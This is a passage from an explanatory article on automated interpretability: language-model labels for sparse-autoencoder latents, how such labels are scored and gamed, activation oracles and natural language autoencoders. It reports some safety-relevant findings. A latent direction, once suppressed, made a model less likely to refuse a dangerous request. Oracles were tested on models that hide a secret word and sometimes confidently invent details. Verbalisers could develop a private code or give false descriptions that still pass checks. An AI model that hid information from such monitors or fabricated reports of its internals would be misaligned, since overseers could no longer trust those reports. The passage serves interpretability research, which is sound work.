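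The choice of excerpts makes a large difference. On average, the explainer wrote better labels when it was given examples from the whole range of activations than when it was given only the strongest. One latent, for example, is most active on the word "buffer" in its various senses, from chemistry to computing. Given only the strongest examples, the explainer wrote a label about buffers as things that separate or protect. Given the wider sample, it added "buff" and "Buffy", as in the television series, and the label's accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.93 on one of the tests described below. For a latent that responds to food, however, the wider sample made the label worse. The strongest examples produced a clear label with an accuracy of 0.89, while the wider sample produced a vague one about prepositions, articles and words for quantity, with an accuracy of 0.54.

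Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a rule for telling texts that activate the latent from texts that do not. Two of their tests apply this idea directly:

- **Detection.** The scorer, another language model, reads the label and five excerpts in random order. For each excerpt, it answers whether the latent is active anywhere in it.
- **Fuzzing.** The scorer again reads the label and five excerpts, but each has some tokens marked. It answers whether the marked tokens are the ones on which the latent is active. Some excerpts have the wrong tokens marked.

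For the label "American football positions", an excerpt about a tight end should get a yes in detection. In fuzzing, it should get a yes if the mark is on "tight end" and a no if the mark is on "about". The two tests can disagree. A label for verbs that link a subject to further information, such as "is", scored 0.9 on fuzzing because the scorer could recognise such verbs when they were marked, but only 0.43 on detection because nearly any text contains one.

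Guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5 on either test, and labels assigned to latents at random scored 0.51. The pipeline's labels had a median accuracy of 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. So the typical label contains information about when its latent is active, but a scorer using it gets about a quarter of the answers wrong.

To compare the tests with human judgement, people rated how well 81 labels fitted a total of 700 excerpts, on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (describes the active tokens). The correlations in the table compare rankings, so 1 means two methods put the labels in the same order. The costs are calculated for 100 excerpts per latent, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer.

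| Test | What the scorer does | Cost per 100,000 latents | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on every token | $3,600 or $18,700 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the right tokens are marked | $676 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Detection | Judges whether the latent is active in the excerpt | $588 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

The lower price for simulation requires access to the probabilities that the scorer assigns to the tokens of its prompt, which companies with the leading closed models don't provide. Fuzzing agrees with simulation more than detection does because fuzzing and simulation both depend on finding the right tokens. Fuzzing also agreed best with people, so in this comparison it was no worse than simulation, despite being cheaper. An even cheaper test compares numerical representations of the label and the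 excerpts. It costs about $50 per 100,000 latents, but its correlation with the human ratings was only 0.32.

Writing labels costs about $200 per million latents, much less than testing them. At that price, labelling all 34 million latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary would cost about $6,700, whereas a person would need the 1,400 working years estimated above. Running both fuzzing and detection on every label would add about $424,000. EleutherAI estimated in a blog post that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with roughly $200,000 with older methods.

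The labels scored about as well as ones written by a person. That is an improvement on GPT-4's labels for neurons in 2023, though the two comparisons used different units and tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a stronger explainer than Llama, but its labels did not score much higher.

### What goes wrong with one-shot labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne applied a more demanding check to Delphi's labels for the first 50 latents of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. They read the labels and wanted each one to be short and clear, cover most of the latent's activations, hold up against attempts to disprove it, and mention any clear effect on the output. Nineteen of the 50 did not meet this standard. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and another seven described the input when the latent was about what comes next. Three were unclear or too long, including an 89-word list of weekdays and times for a latent that the researchers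 summed up in 14 words. The other two were wrong, including one that described a latent as responding to short substrings when it responds to tokens that end in "u".

Fifty latents from one layer are a small sample, and the standard was strict. But the errors also occurred because the explainer was given a limited set of examples, was given only inputs, and could not test its explanation. Each later system is designed to remove at least one of these limits.

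### Labels from a latent's effect on the output

Some latents are hard to describe by their inputs because their main role is to influence the next token. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word should begin with a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and the activating texts would look the same either way. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words connected with reputation. Its inputs have no simple description because it activates wherever such words are likely to follow. An explainer would have to reproduce much of the model's own reasoning to predict those places, whereas the latent's effect on the output is easy to see.

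Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) added this kind of evidence to the usual pipeline. As Liu and Deng (2026) explain in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, this method estimates which tokens the latent promotes, much as Bricken and colleagues did by hand for their Arabic-script latent. The estimate helps a language model write a fuller label.

A label about outputs also needs a test about outputs. The intervention score that Paulo and colleagues propose compares text that the model generates normally with text that it generates while the researcher changes the latent's value. The scorer reads both and measures how likely the label seems after each:

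intervention score = average of [log p(label | changed text) − log p(label | normal text)]

If the label is "words about reputation" and the changed text is full of them, the label becomes more likely and the score is positive. Very strong interventions can force the same few words every time, which makes their effects trivial to describe. Scores are therefore comparable only between interventions that alter the output by the same amount. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some latents that appear meaningless in the usual pipeline may just need a different type of label.

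### Labels from the weights

Labels based on example texts also depend on the choice of corpus. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes WeightLens, a method that labels features from the model's weights instead and needs neither a corpus nor an explainer. It works on transcoders, which imitate an MLP, and not on SAEs.

WeightLens compares the vector that determines when a latent activates with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. Tokens that match exceptionally well become candidates for the label, as do tokens from the labels of earlier-layer latents that connect strongly to this one. The method then runs each candidate through the model and keeps only those that activate the latent. The label lists the remaining words, with different forms of the same word merged. It can also include the tokens that the latent promotes.

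This produced validated labels for 58.8 per cent of latents in GPT-2 Small, 32.7 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B. These labels generally did better than example-based ones on tests of how clearly the label describes the trigger and how strongly the latent responds to it. They did worse on a test of whether the latent is active only on matching texts, probably because many latents also depend on context that a list of words leaves out.

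For those latents, the same team's CircuitLens returns to example texts, traces which earlier tokens contributed to the activation through the attention blocks, and hides the rest from the explainer. One latent in Gemma 2 2B seemed to be active on unrelated nouns. With the other words hidden, it turned out to respond to things that the text had already mentioned, signalled by words such as "the", "this" and "former".

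Liu and Deng apply a similar idea to SAEs and ask how many latents have a token-level meaning. They list the ten tokens that a latent promotes most and check whether these are similar in spelling, whether the model represents them similarly, and whether the effect is concentrated on a few tokens. One latent that passes all three checks promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". About 24 per cent of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 26 per cent in Gemma 2 9B pass. Liu and Deng set the cut-offs so that half the latents in one chosen layer would pass each check, so these shares are more useful for comparing layers than for counting meaningful latents.

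Liu and Deng also tested whether the tokens they identified were the ones affected. They switched off latents that had passed and compared the effect on each latent's top token with the effect of switching off a similar latent that had failed. Switching off the latent that had passed had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and layer. Other latents had large effects on attention in the next layer, changing which earlier tokens the model attended to. Such a latent may have a specific function without corresponding to any topic or word, and an explainer given only example texts would probably label it with a topic anyway.

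### Agents that revise their labels

A human researcher who thought of the label "Arabic script" would next look for texts that might contradict it. Language models can do this too with the right tools. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, a system that proposes a label, tests it and revises it. For each label, InterpAgent writes 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them through the model. It then scores the label on seven measures, including versions of detection and fuzzing, looks at where the label did worst, and writes a new one.

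For example, one latent in the first layer of a Gemma 2 model received the one-shot label "Expressions related to knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology and troubleshooting". The label was vague, yet it scored a respectable 0.89 on InterpAgent's version of detection. But when the agent wrote new texts to fit the label, they activated the latent no more than the control texts did.

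The top examples were in informal French, which the label had left out. The first revision added it, and the difference between matching texts and controls rose from 0 to 2.24 standard deviations. The second revision, "Informal French syntax and colloquial expressions in tech troubleshooting contexts", reached 2.53 and ranked first overall. The third and fourth revisions meant almost the same thing, yet the third scored −0.72, meaning its matching texts activated the latent less than the controls did. With only 12 texts on each side, the scores evidently depend a good deal on which texts the agent writes. The evidence for "French" is strong, because all four revisions include it and the top examples confirm it. It is weaker for "troubleshooting", because that was in the first label and every revision kept it.

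Over many latents, the best label was a revision in 64 per cent of cases when GPT-4o mini ran the system, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each comparison included one original label and up to four revisions, so if all five were equally good, a revision would come out best 80 per cent of the time by chance. Against that baseline, Gemini's result shows no improvement, GPT-4o mini's is worse than chance, and Claude's is only slightly better and comes from just 60 latents. InterpAgent clearly repairs some bad labels, as the French example shows, but these percentages don't establish that it improves the typical label.

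Parkhamchuk and Payne built a similar agent to address the failures they had found in Delphi's labels, but reported no overall gain. Averaged over three tests and 27 latents, their agent scored 81.6 per cent and Delphi 83.8 per cent, and each had the best label for 13 latents. The agent did fix some individual errors. For example, Delphi had attributed one latent's activity to the word "on", and the agent found that the latent responds to television-related nouns. But the agent seldom used its tool for changing a latent and observing the output, because the results did not help its score.

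Agents also cost more. InterpAgent makes 13 language model calls per latent instead of one, which costs about $0.006 with GPT-4o mini. Parkhamchuk and Payne paid between $0.39 and $1.70 per latent, so labelling a dictionary of 34 million latents would cost at least $13 million. Agents therefore make more sense for latents that someone already has a reason to care about.

### Reading a direction without examples

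The usual pipeline has to process millions of tokens again for every new SAE. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, avoid this by training a language model to turn a decoder direction straight into a label. The model receives a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation. At one layer, the researchers add the latent's direction to the activations of several tokens in the prompt:

h′ = h + α n v

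Here h is the original activation, v is the decoder direction scaled to length 1, n is the average length of the activations at those tokens, and α, normally 0.2, sets the strength. The later layers process the altered activations, and the model writes a label for the latent without being given any text on which the latent was active.

Untrained models are very bad at this, so the researchers trained the model's later layers on up to 48,000 latents with existing labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE latents. They then tested it on latents it had not seen, and another language model judged whether each new label agreed with Neuronpedia's. Labels from the best version, based on Gemma 3 27B, agreed for 52.3 per cent of latents that met the quality standard for the training data and 56.1 per cent of those that met a stricter one. Agreement was 80.5 per cent on a set of latents from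 the start of the dictionary, which in that type of SAE is trained to capture the most important structure. The untrained model's labels agreed for between 1 and 3 per cent of latents.

After training on only 1,500 labels, the system reached 36.4 per cent on the first of these sets, which suggests the model already had much of the necessary ability. The trained system also worked on another SAE for the same layer without further training. It did worse in later layers, where the model has fewer steps left to process the direction, and with smaller models. The best result for Gemma 3 1B was below 20 per cent on the first set.

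Agreement isn't the same as accuracy, because the Neuronpedia labels can be wrong. For a latent that is always most active on the word "forever", Neuronpedia had "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the new system wrote "forever", which seems closer. It could also inherit mistakes from the labels it learned from. And since Meng and colleagues removed latents with unclear patterns from both the training data and the main test sets, their results say little about the latents that most need a new method. (Natural language autoencoders, a related approach, describe whole activations instead of single latents.)

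### What people still have to do

Language models now write most of the labels. They can label dictionaries too large for a person to read, and their labels are about as good as those people write from the same kind of evidence. The labels fall short mostly on latents without a compact pattern. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison, the best label from any method, including human experts, averaged 91.6 per cent for latents that respond mostly to one token, but 76.7 per cent for those whose activity was spread over many tokens. A better explainer may not help much if the latent has no simple meaning.

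People still have to judge which features matter. OpenAI noted that most of its well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and correlation and detection scores could not have shown which ones were. InterpAgent goes a little further because it can search for latents related to a topic. In one test, the user asked for something related to explosives, and the system found a relevant direction. Suppressing it made Gemma 2 2B less likely to refuse a dangerous request but left an unrelated refusal intact. But the user had to choose the topic, and somebody still has to decide how worrying the result is and what to do about it.

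Language models can now check labels by writing test cases, running them and changing a latent to see what happens, which covers most of what Bricken and colleagues did by hand. But the models optimise a score that people designed. Parkhamchuk and Payne asked experienced interpretability researchers to label the same 27 latents, with tools for testing prompts and changing activations. The experts averaged 67.6 per cent, well below both automated methods, and had the best label for only one latent. For a latent active in phrases such as "so far", "thus far" and "to date", the expert's label listed all three and scored 59 per cent on detection, while Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 per cent.

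## Does a high score show that a label is right?

Delphi's label for the "so far" latent scored higher than the expert's fuller one, but it is not obviously better. A high score supports a label only if the scorer could not have done as well without it.

### Balanced accuracy

In detection and fuzzing, the scorer answers yes or no for each excerpt. A typical fuzzing run on Neuronpedia has 20 positives, which are excerpts where the latent is active, and 5 negatives, where it is not. A scorer that always answers yes would be right 80 per cent of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving the two groups equal weight:

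balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of positives accepted + share of negatives rejected)

A scorer that accepts 18 of the 20 positives and rejects 4 of the 5 negatives gets ½ × (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. One that always answers yes gets ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5, no better than guessing.

### A rule that never reads the label

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for ways to do well on these tests without using the label. One rule, which only counts the marked tokens in each excerpt, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 on 1,001 stored runs for 500 randomly chosen latents in GPT-2 small. The language models that had scored the same runs reached 0.838.

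The rule works because the scoring code marks positives and negatives differently. On a positive, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30 per cent of the highest in that excerpt. Negatives have no activations, so the code marks a fixed number of tokens on each, equal to the average number of active tokens per positive, rounded up. That average includes tokens below the 30 per cent threshold, so negatives end up with more marks than positives, 3.6 on average against 1.9.

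Suppose that in every positive excerpt the latent has activations of 1, 8, 2 and 1 on four tokens and zero elsewhere. Only the 8 is above the threshold of 2.4, so each positive excerpt has one mark, but each negative excerpt has four. Answering yes to excerpts with one mark and no to excerpts with four gets every item right, whatever the label.

The rule's score of 0.969 is generous, because the rule uses the number four, which the scorer never receives. Chen also tried rules that work without it. One treats the highest mark count in a run as the sign of a negative, and it scored 0.905. Chen found this rule after seeing the data, so a second test applied it unchanged to 500 new latents, where it scored 0.902 against 0.844 for the language models. Another rule, applied to one excerpt at a time, gives a yes if the marks form an unbroken stretch. It scored 0.913 on the new latents.

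The evidence from Gemma 2 2B is weaker because it comes from only 27 runs on 12 latents. The counting rule scored 0.981 when it had the number, compared with 0.794 for the language models. Without the number it scored 0.837, but the uncertainty is too large to tell whether it does better than the language models. The unbroken-stretch rule scored 0.730, below the language models.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them by running the scoring code again. The item order in the rebuilt runs matched the stored runs in all 2,030 cases, which is good evidence that the reconstruction is right.

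Other test sets contain different cues:

| Test items | What gives the answer away | Rule that uses only this cue | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, GPT-2 small | Negatives have more marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| The same items | The middle token usually has a mark only on positives | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, Gemma 2 2B | Negatives have more marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
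| OpenAI simulation, GPT-2 XL | The five most activating texts come first in the file | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The last row gives correlations, and the others give balanced accuracy. GPT-4 did not see the file order when it simulated OpenAI's neurons, so it could not have used it. The row shows that GPT-4 scored lower than a rule that predicts activity on every token of the first five texts and none elsewhere.

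### Did the scorers use the cues?

These results show that a score of 0.838 is possible without the label, but not that the language models ignored the label. To test whether they did, Chen gave each negative the marks of a positive, so the marks no longer distinguished the two. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001, so that model had apparently not relied on the marks. The evidence for Gemini 2.0 Flash is less clear. It accepted positives 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark, but those excerpts may also have been harder to judge.

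Chen also ran a simulation test on ordinary web text, cutting excerpts at random positions so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere in them. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among set answers instead of generating text. Over 49 latents, its predictions had an average correlation with the real activations of 0.331 when it was given the right labels and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled. Always guessing the middle token gave 0.003. An open model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The labels therefore contain information about when the latents are active.

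The cues make the level of a score hard to interpret, but they don't necessarily change which latents or dictionaries score best. Jev ranked the 49 latents similarly on Neuronpedia's excerpts and on ordinary text, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Chen found no proof, by a criterion fixed in advance, that the cue had changed the ranking. This is weak reassurance, because Chen also found no harm when using the same test on a planted cue. The planted cue hardly changed the ranking, so nobody knows how large a change the test would detect. These results don't establish whether published rankings are right.

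### Do the same latents come out on top?

Rankings also change when researchers repeat the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied four choices that should matter little: the corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the label. They compared the effect of these choices with that of changing the SAE design. In both models and on all four tests they tried, the four choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design did. For simulation scores in the smaller model, the random draw alone accounted for 59 per cent of the variation and the SAE design for less than 7 per cent.

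Average scores concealed this. The mean detection score in the smaller model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on four corpora, yet the ten best latents on one random draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict. To measure such instability, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variation between latents / (variation between latents + variation within the same latent)

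An intraclass correlation (ICC) near 1 means that each latent keeps roughly the same score when the test is repeated, and values below 0.5 conventionally count as poor. Detection was the most stable test overall, but its ICC between random draws was 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in the other. When only the wording of the label changed, fuzzing had an ICC of about 0.25, while simulation and detection were above 0.8.

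Some variation in scores between corpora is reasonable, since a latent for computer code will score poorly on Wikipedia. That can't explain differences between random draws from one corpus. The study covered only one layer in each model and one scorer, so the exact shares may not carry over, but a researcher who picks the ten best latents from one draw will probably get a different ten from the next.

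But a stable result can still be inaccurate. Chen points out that this method can't detect a cue that is present in every version of a test, because such a cue adds no variation.

### Labels that are too broad

OpenAI's neuron labels from 2023 show a different weakness. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6 per cent. Only 64 per cent of the texts that fitted a label activated its neuron, and only 50 per cent of the texts that activated a neuron fitted its label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was inactive on a sentence about Thursday but active on one about Philadelphia.

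A label can be this inaccurate and still get a high score because of how OpenAI chose the texts. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The test uses five texts that activate the neuron strongly, which all contain "2000", and five random ones. If 1 per cent of texts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent. The other 95 per cent of the time, the test cannot reveal the mistake.

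Vague wording makes such mistakes harder to identify. More than 30 per cent of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". The label "mentions of pizza and related food items" is similarly vague, because it is unclear whether pasta counts.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) turned the problem into a general check on scoring methods. Its example is a neuron that responds to pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

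| Label | Share of activating pictures that the label covers | Share of covered pictures that activate the neuron | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first measure can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and the second can't distinguish "pet" from "dog". Only the overlap identifies the right label. It is the number of pictures that the label covers and that also activate the neuron, divided by the number that meet at least one of those conditions. Checking whether a neuron's top examples fit the label amounts to using the first measure alone, so it favours labels that are too broad.

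Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 scoring measures. They took a correct set of answers and made two flawed versions, one too narrow, with half the positives removed at random, and one too broad, with as many false ones added. The score from a good measure should fall in both cases. Only five measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the overlap measure and two others that combine both kinds of error. Correlation failed when half the texts came from the top activations, as in OpenAI's test.

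Balanced accuracy failed too, because most latents are rarely active. If a latent is active on 10 of 100,000 excerpts, and its label fits those 10 and 10 others, half of the label's predictions of activity are wrong. But the label correctly rules out 99,980 of the 99,990 negatives, so its balanced accuracy is 0.99995. Its F1 score, one of the measures that passed, is 0.67. Balanced accuracy is still useful for test sets like Neuronpedia's, but only if the negatives include texts that a label might wrongly cover.

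### Labels that miss what a neuron does

A label can also predict when a neuron is active without identifying its role in the model's computation. Huang and colleagues tested for this by swapping activations between prompts. If a neuron encodes the year in "The year after 2023 is", then replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001.

Huang and colleagues ran tests of this kind for numbers, verbs, times and places, choosing neurons by their GPT-4 labels, at random, or by how closely their activations tracked the concept. The neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as the random ones, except on tasks with numbers, where they had somewhat more. Those chosen by activation had far more effect. So the model did have neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the labels were little help in finding them. Part of the problem may be using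 single neurons as the unit, since Huang and colleagues found no task where changing just one was enough.

### Scoring without labels

Interpretability can also be tested without a label. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) give a judge five excerpts, four that activate a latent and one intruder that doesn't. If the judge can find the intruder, the other four must have something recognisable in common, even if nobody can put it into words. A judge who guessed would be right 20 per cent of the time.

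The two researchers did the task themselves for 105 latents from a very small language model and were right 64 per cent of the time. They scored above 80 per cent on a third of the latents and below 30 per cent on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs, close to the researchers' agreement with each other, which was 0.87 on a smaller set.

Among ordinary label-based tests, fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the human results, and detection scores only 0.48. This supports EleutherAI's earlier finding that fuzzing is closer to human judgement, although van der Ben and colleagues found fuzzing less stable.

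Intruder detection removes the explainer as a source of error, but it can't show whether a particular label is right. The placement of the marked tokens could also reveal the intruder. The intruder has about as many marked tokens as the other excerpts, so counting them won't identify it, but its marks are in random places. They could stand out when a latent is usually active on several neighbouring tokens.

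### Three reasons for a bad result

A small exploratory experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 shows that a low score can be hard to interpret. It labelled 40 latents from a Gemma 3 model in two ways. One set of labels was based on the texts that activated the latents most, and the other on descriptions of the model's activations on those texts, written by a verbaliser (a language model trained to describe activations in words). Both sets scored close to chance on detection and fuzzing.

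One latent had a label about Redbubble, a website that sells printed goods. Its top three examples were about Redbubble, but the fourth seemed to come from a honey shop, the seventh was a software release note, and the eighth was about an Indian bandit. The explainer saw only the first five examples, and the test used the next ten.

The label may have been wrong because five examples were too few, the latent may have no short description, or the test may have been bad. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and 40 latents from one layer are too few to say much about either method.

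Using several measures can help to distinguish a poor label from a unit that responds to several unrelated things. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) scores each label on measures that include whether new texts written from the label activate the unit and whether strong activations occur only on matching texts. One unit responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". Its strongest natural examples matched the label, but new texts about belts did little to activate it. A more specific label would fix that. Another unit's label correctly described its main theme, but unrelated texts also activated the unit strongly. That unit is polysemantic, so the label was not the main problem.

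Intruder detection can also help explain why a label scores badly. If people can find the intruder, the latent has a recognisable pattern and the fault is probably in the label or the test. If they can't, the latent may have no pattern visible in short excerpts. Shuffled labels are the easiest way to recognise a bad test, since a test that gives them high scores can't be measuring what the labels mean.

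### What a sound test needs

The test should use texts that the explainer has not seen, cut at random positions, with marks placed the same way on positives and negatives. Small technical details matter too. When Chen recomputed activations for GPT-2 small, their typical correlation with Neuronpedia's values was 0.98 with the special token that marks the start of a text and 0.08 without it.

The negative examples should include near misses as well as random texts. Lamsiyah and colleagues count a label as well supported only if it holds for near misses and distinguishes the latent from similar ones. Few labels meet the second condition. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents with labels written by experts and found that 82 per cent shared their label with at least one other. The experts labelled 101 of them "plural nouns".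 Some of these may rightly share the label, since they come from two models and many layers, and different layers can represent the same thing. But the experts' notes on some of them mention differences that the label leaves out, such as being active mainly in algebra or in scientific text.

McCann proposes testing a latent's label on texts that activate that latent but not its closest neighbours, and on texts that do the reverse. This would take roughly 32 times as much work as ordinary detection, so it makes most sense for latents people plan to rely on.

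The score also needs a baseline. Chen recommends reporting the best score any rule can get without the label. Chen treats a score as evidence only if it beats this baseline with the real label and fails to beat it with a shuffled one. Repeating the test on new random draws shows how much of the score is due to chance. If a label describes a latent's effect on the model's output, researchers also have to change the latent and check whether the predicted effect occurs.

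People still have to check the scorer. In *C²R* (2026), a paper on training SAEs, GPT-5-mini's judgements matched people's 97.3 per cent of the time, but the correlation was only 0.74. A match rate can be high simply because one answer is much more common than the other, a problem that balanced accuracy addresses. For *From Input to Output* (2026), which describes a labelling agent, two researchers rated the labels of 40 latents without seeing the agent's scores. They agreed on whether a label was plausible 92.5 per cent of the time, and the agent's scores matched their decisions about as often.

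These checks are small, and they show that a scorer judges labels much as people do. People can be wrong in the same way, like the annotators who found patterns in random sets of BERT sentences. Human judgement is a good standard for whether a text fits a description, but a plausible description may still miss what the model uses the latent for.

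## Can a model describe its activations in words directly?

The labels discussed so far describe single latents or neurons. A verbaliser describes a whole activation, much as SAEVerbalizer describes a single decoder direction. It uses ordinary language instead of a dictionary of latents, so it can describe things for which no SAE has a latent.

Training one is difficult. Researchers can collect any number of activations, but nobody knows the correct description of any of them.

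### Questions with known answers

One way round this is to ask only about things the researcher already knows. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trained a model to answer questions about activations taken from conversations that contained a planted instruction. If the instruction tells the assistant to talk like a pirate, for example, the researchers know the right answer to a question about the assistant's tone, even when the activations come from later in the conversation.

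Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened the training to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions about texts that already had labels, such as whether a review is positive. They also trained the model to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations, which needs no labels. The activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. As with SAEVerbalizer, the researchers feed in an activation by adding it to the oracle's own activation at a placeholder token, but here they first scale it to match the length of the oracle's activation.

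The oracles were tested on models with planted secrets. Twenty "taboo" models, for example, give hints about a secret word but never state it. The oracles named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracles had not been trained on activations from these models, and the word did not appear in the prompts, so they must have got it from the activations.

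The oracles are also often wrong, and they answer even when they have little evidence, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the released Qwen3 oracles gave answers too vague to disprove and, when asked for specifics, confidently made up details. It attributes many apparent successes to text inversion, where the oracle recovers the words near the activation and answers from those, as anyone with the original text could.

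A supervised verbaliser can train only on questions with known answers, which are rarely the questions an auditor most wants to ask. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training data in several ways, but they expect the largest gains to come from a better unsupervised task.

### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic published one such task in May 2026. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. A verbaliser turns an activation into text, and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the same information. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has the same form as an SAE, with a passage of English in place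 of the sparse code.

Both parts begin as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation comes from. The researchers scale the activation h to length 1, multiply it by a constant and insert it into the verbaliser's prompt in place of one token. The verbaliser writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only z and returns its estimate, R(z). Training tries to reduce

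loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

over many activations and over the descriptions that the verbaliser might write for each. Explained variance has the same meaning as for an SAE.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and activations as targets. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because a choice between words can't be adjusted by small amounts. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each description's reward is the negative of its reconstruction error. If two descriptions have errors of 0.4 and 0.6, training makes the verbaliser more likely to write the one with the error of 0.4.

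This doesn't work without initial training, because an ordinary language model has never been given one of its own later activations in place of a word and produces nonsense when it is. So the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list the four or five features that a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. Claude saw only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what the activations contain. The researchers then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This warm start gives an explained variance of about 0.3 to 0.4.

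During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to readable English. In outline, the reward becomes

reward = −‖h − R(z)‖² − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the verbaliser's word probabilities have moved from those it had after the warm start. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, and it was 0.01 when Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, repeated the method on Qwen3-8B. By the end of training, Anthropic's NLAs reached an explained variance of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

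### What the training rewards

The loss does not depend on whether the text is true or readable by a person, so two models trained together could develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while explained variance kept rising. To look for a code in the finished NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Explained variance dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning. As another check, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) compares the usual reconstructor with one that did not train alongside the verbaliser and so could make little use of a private code.

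The verbaliser could also copy the input, since the same words would put the reconstructor into much the same state. Anthropic's NLAs sometimes quote the text but can't reproduce all of it, because the training texts are longer than the descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing found more copying when they gave the verbaliser activations from 12 neighbouring tokens. On average, its descriptions then repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version.

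A false description can be just as useful to the reconstructor as a true one, because the reconstructor can learn to reverse substitutions that the verbaliser makes consistently. Slava Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method and posted it in March 2026 as *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. In one example, the text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, but the verbaliser described Sarah giving away marbles. The descriptions were still specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Chalnev took this as a sign that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good.

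The descriptions weren't especially good. For multiplication problems with two-digit answers, a linear probe could read the first digit of the answer from the activation every time, but only 52 per cent of the descriptions included that digit. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally that reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation, and that a description can pass this test while being wrong about what the activation represents.

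Chalnev also points out that a verbaliser can do its own computation. If it recovers an arithmetic problem from the activation, it may work out the answer while writing, and a reader can't tell whether the model under study had already computed it.

### Editing a plan

Despite these possible problems, the descriptions might still be informative in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions are related to what the model does next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", which the model usually completes with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit.

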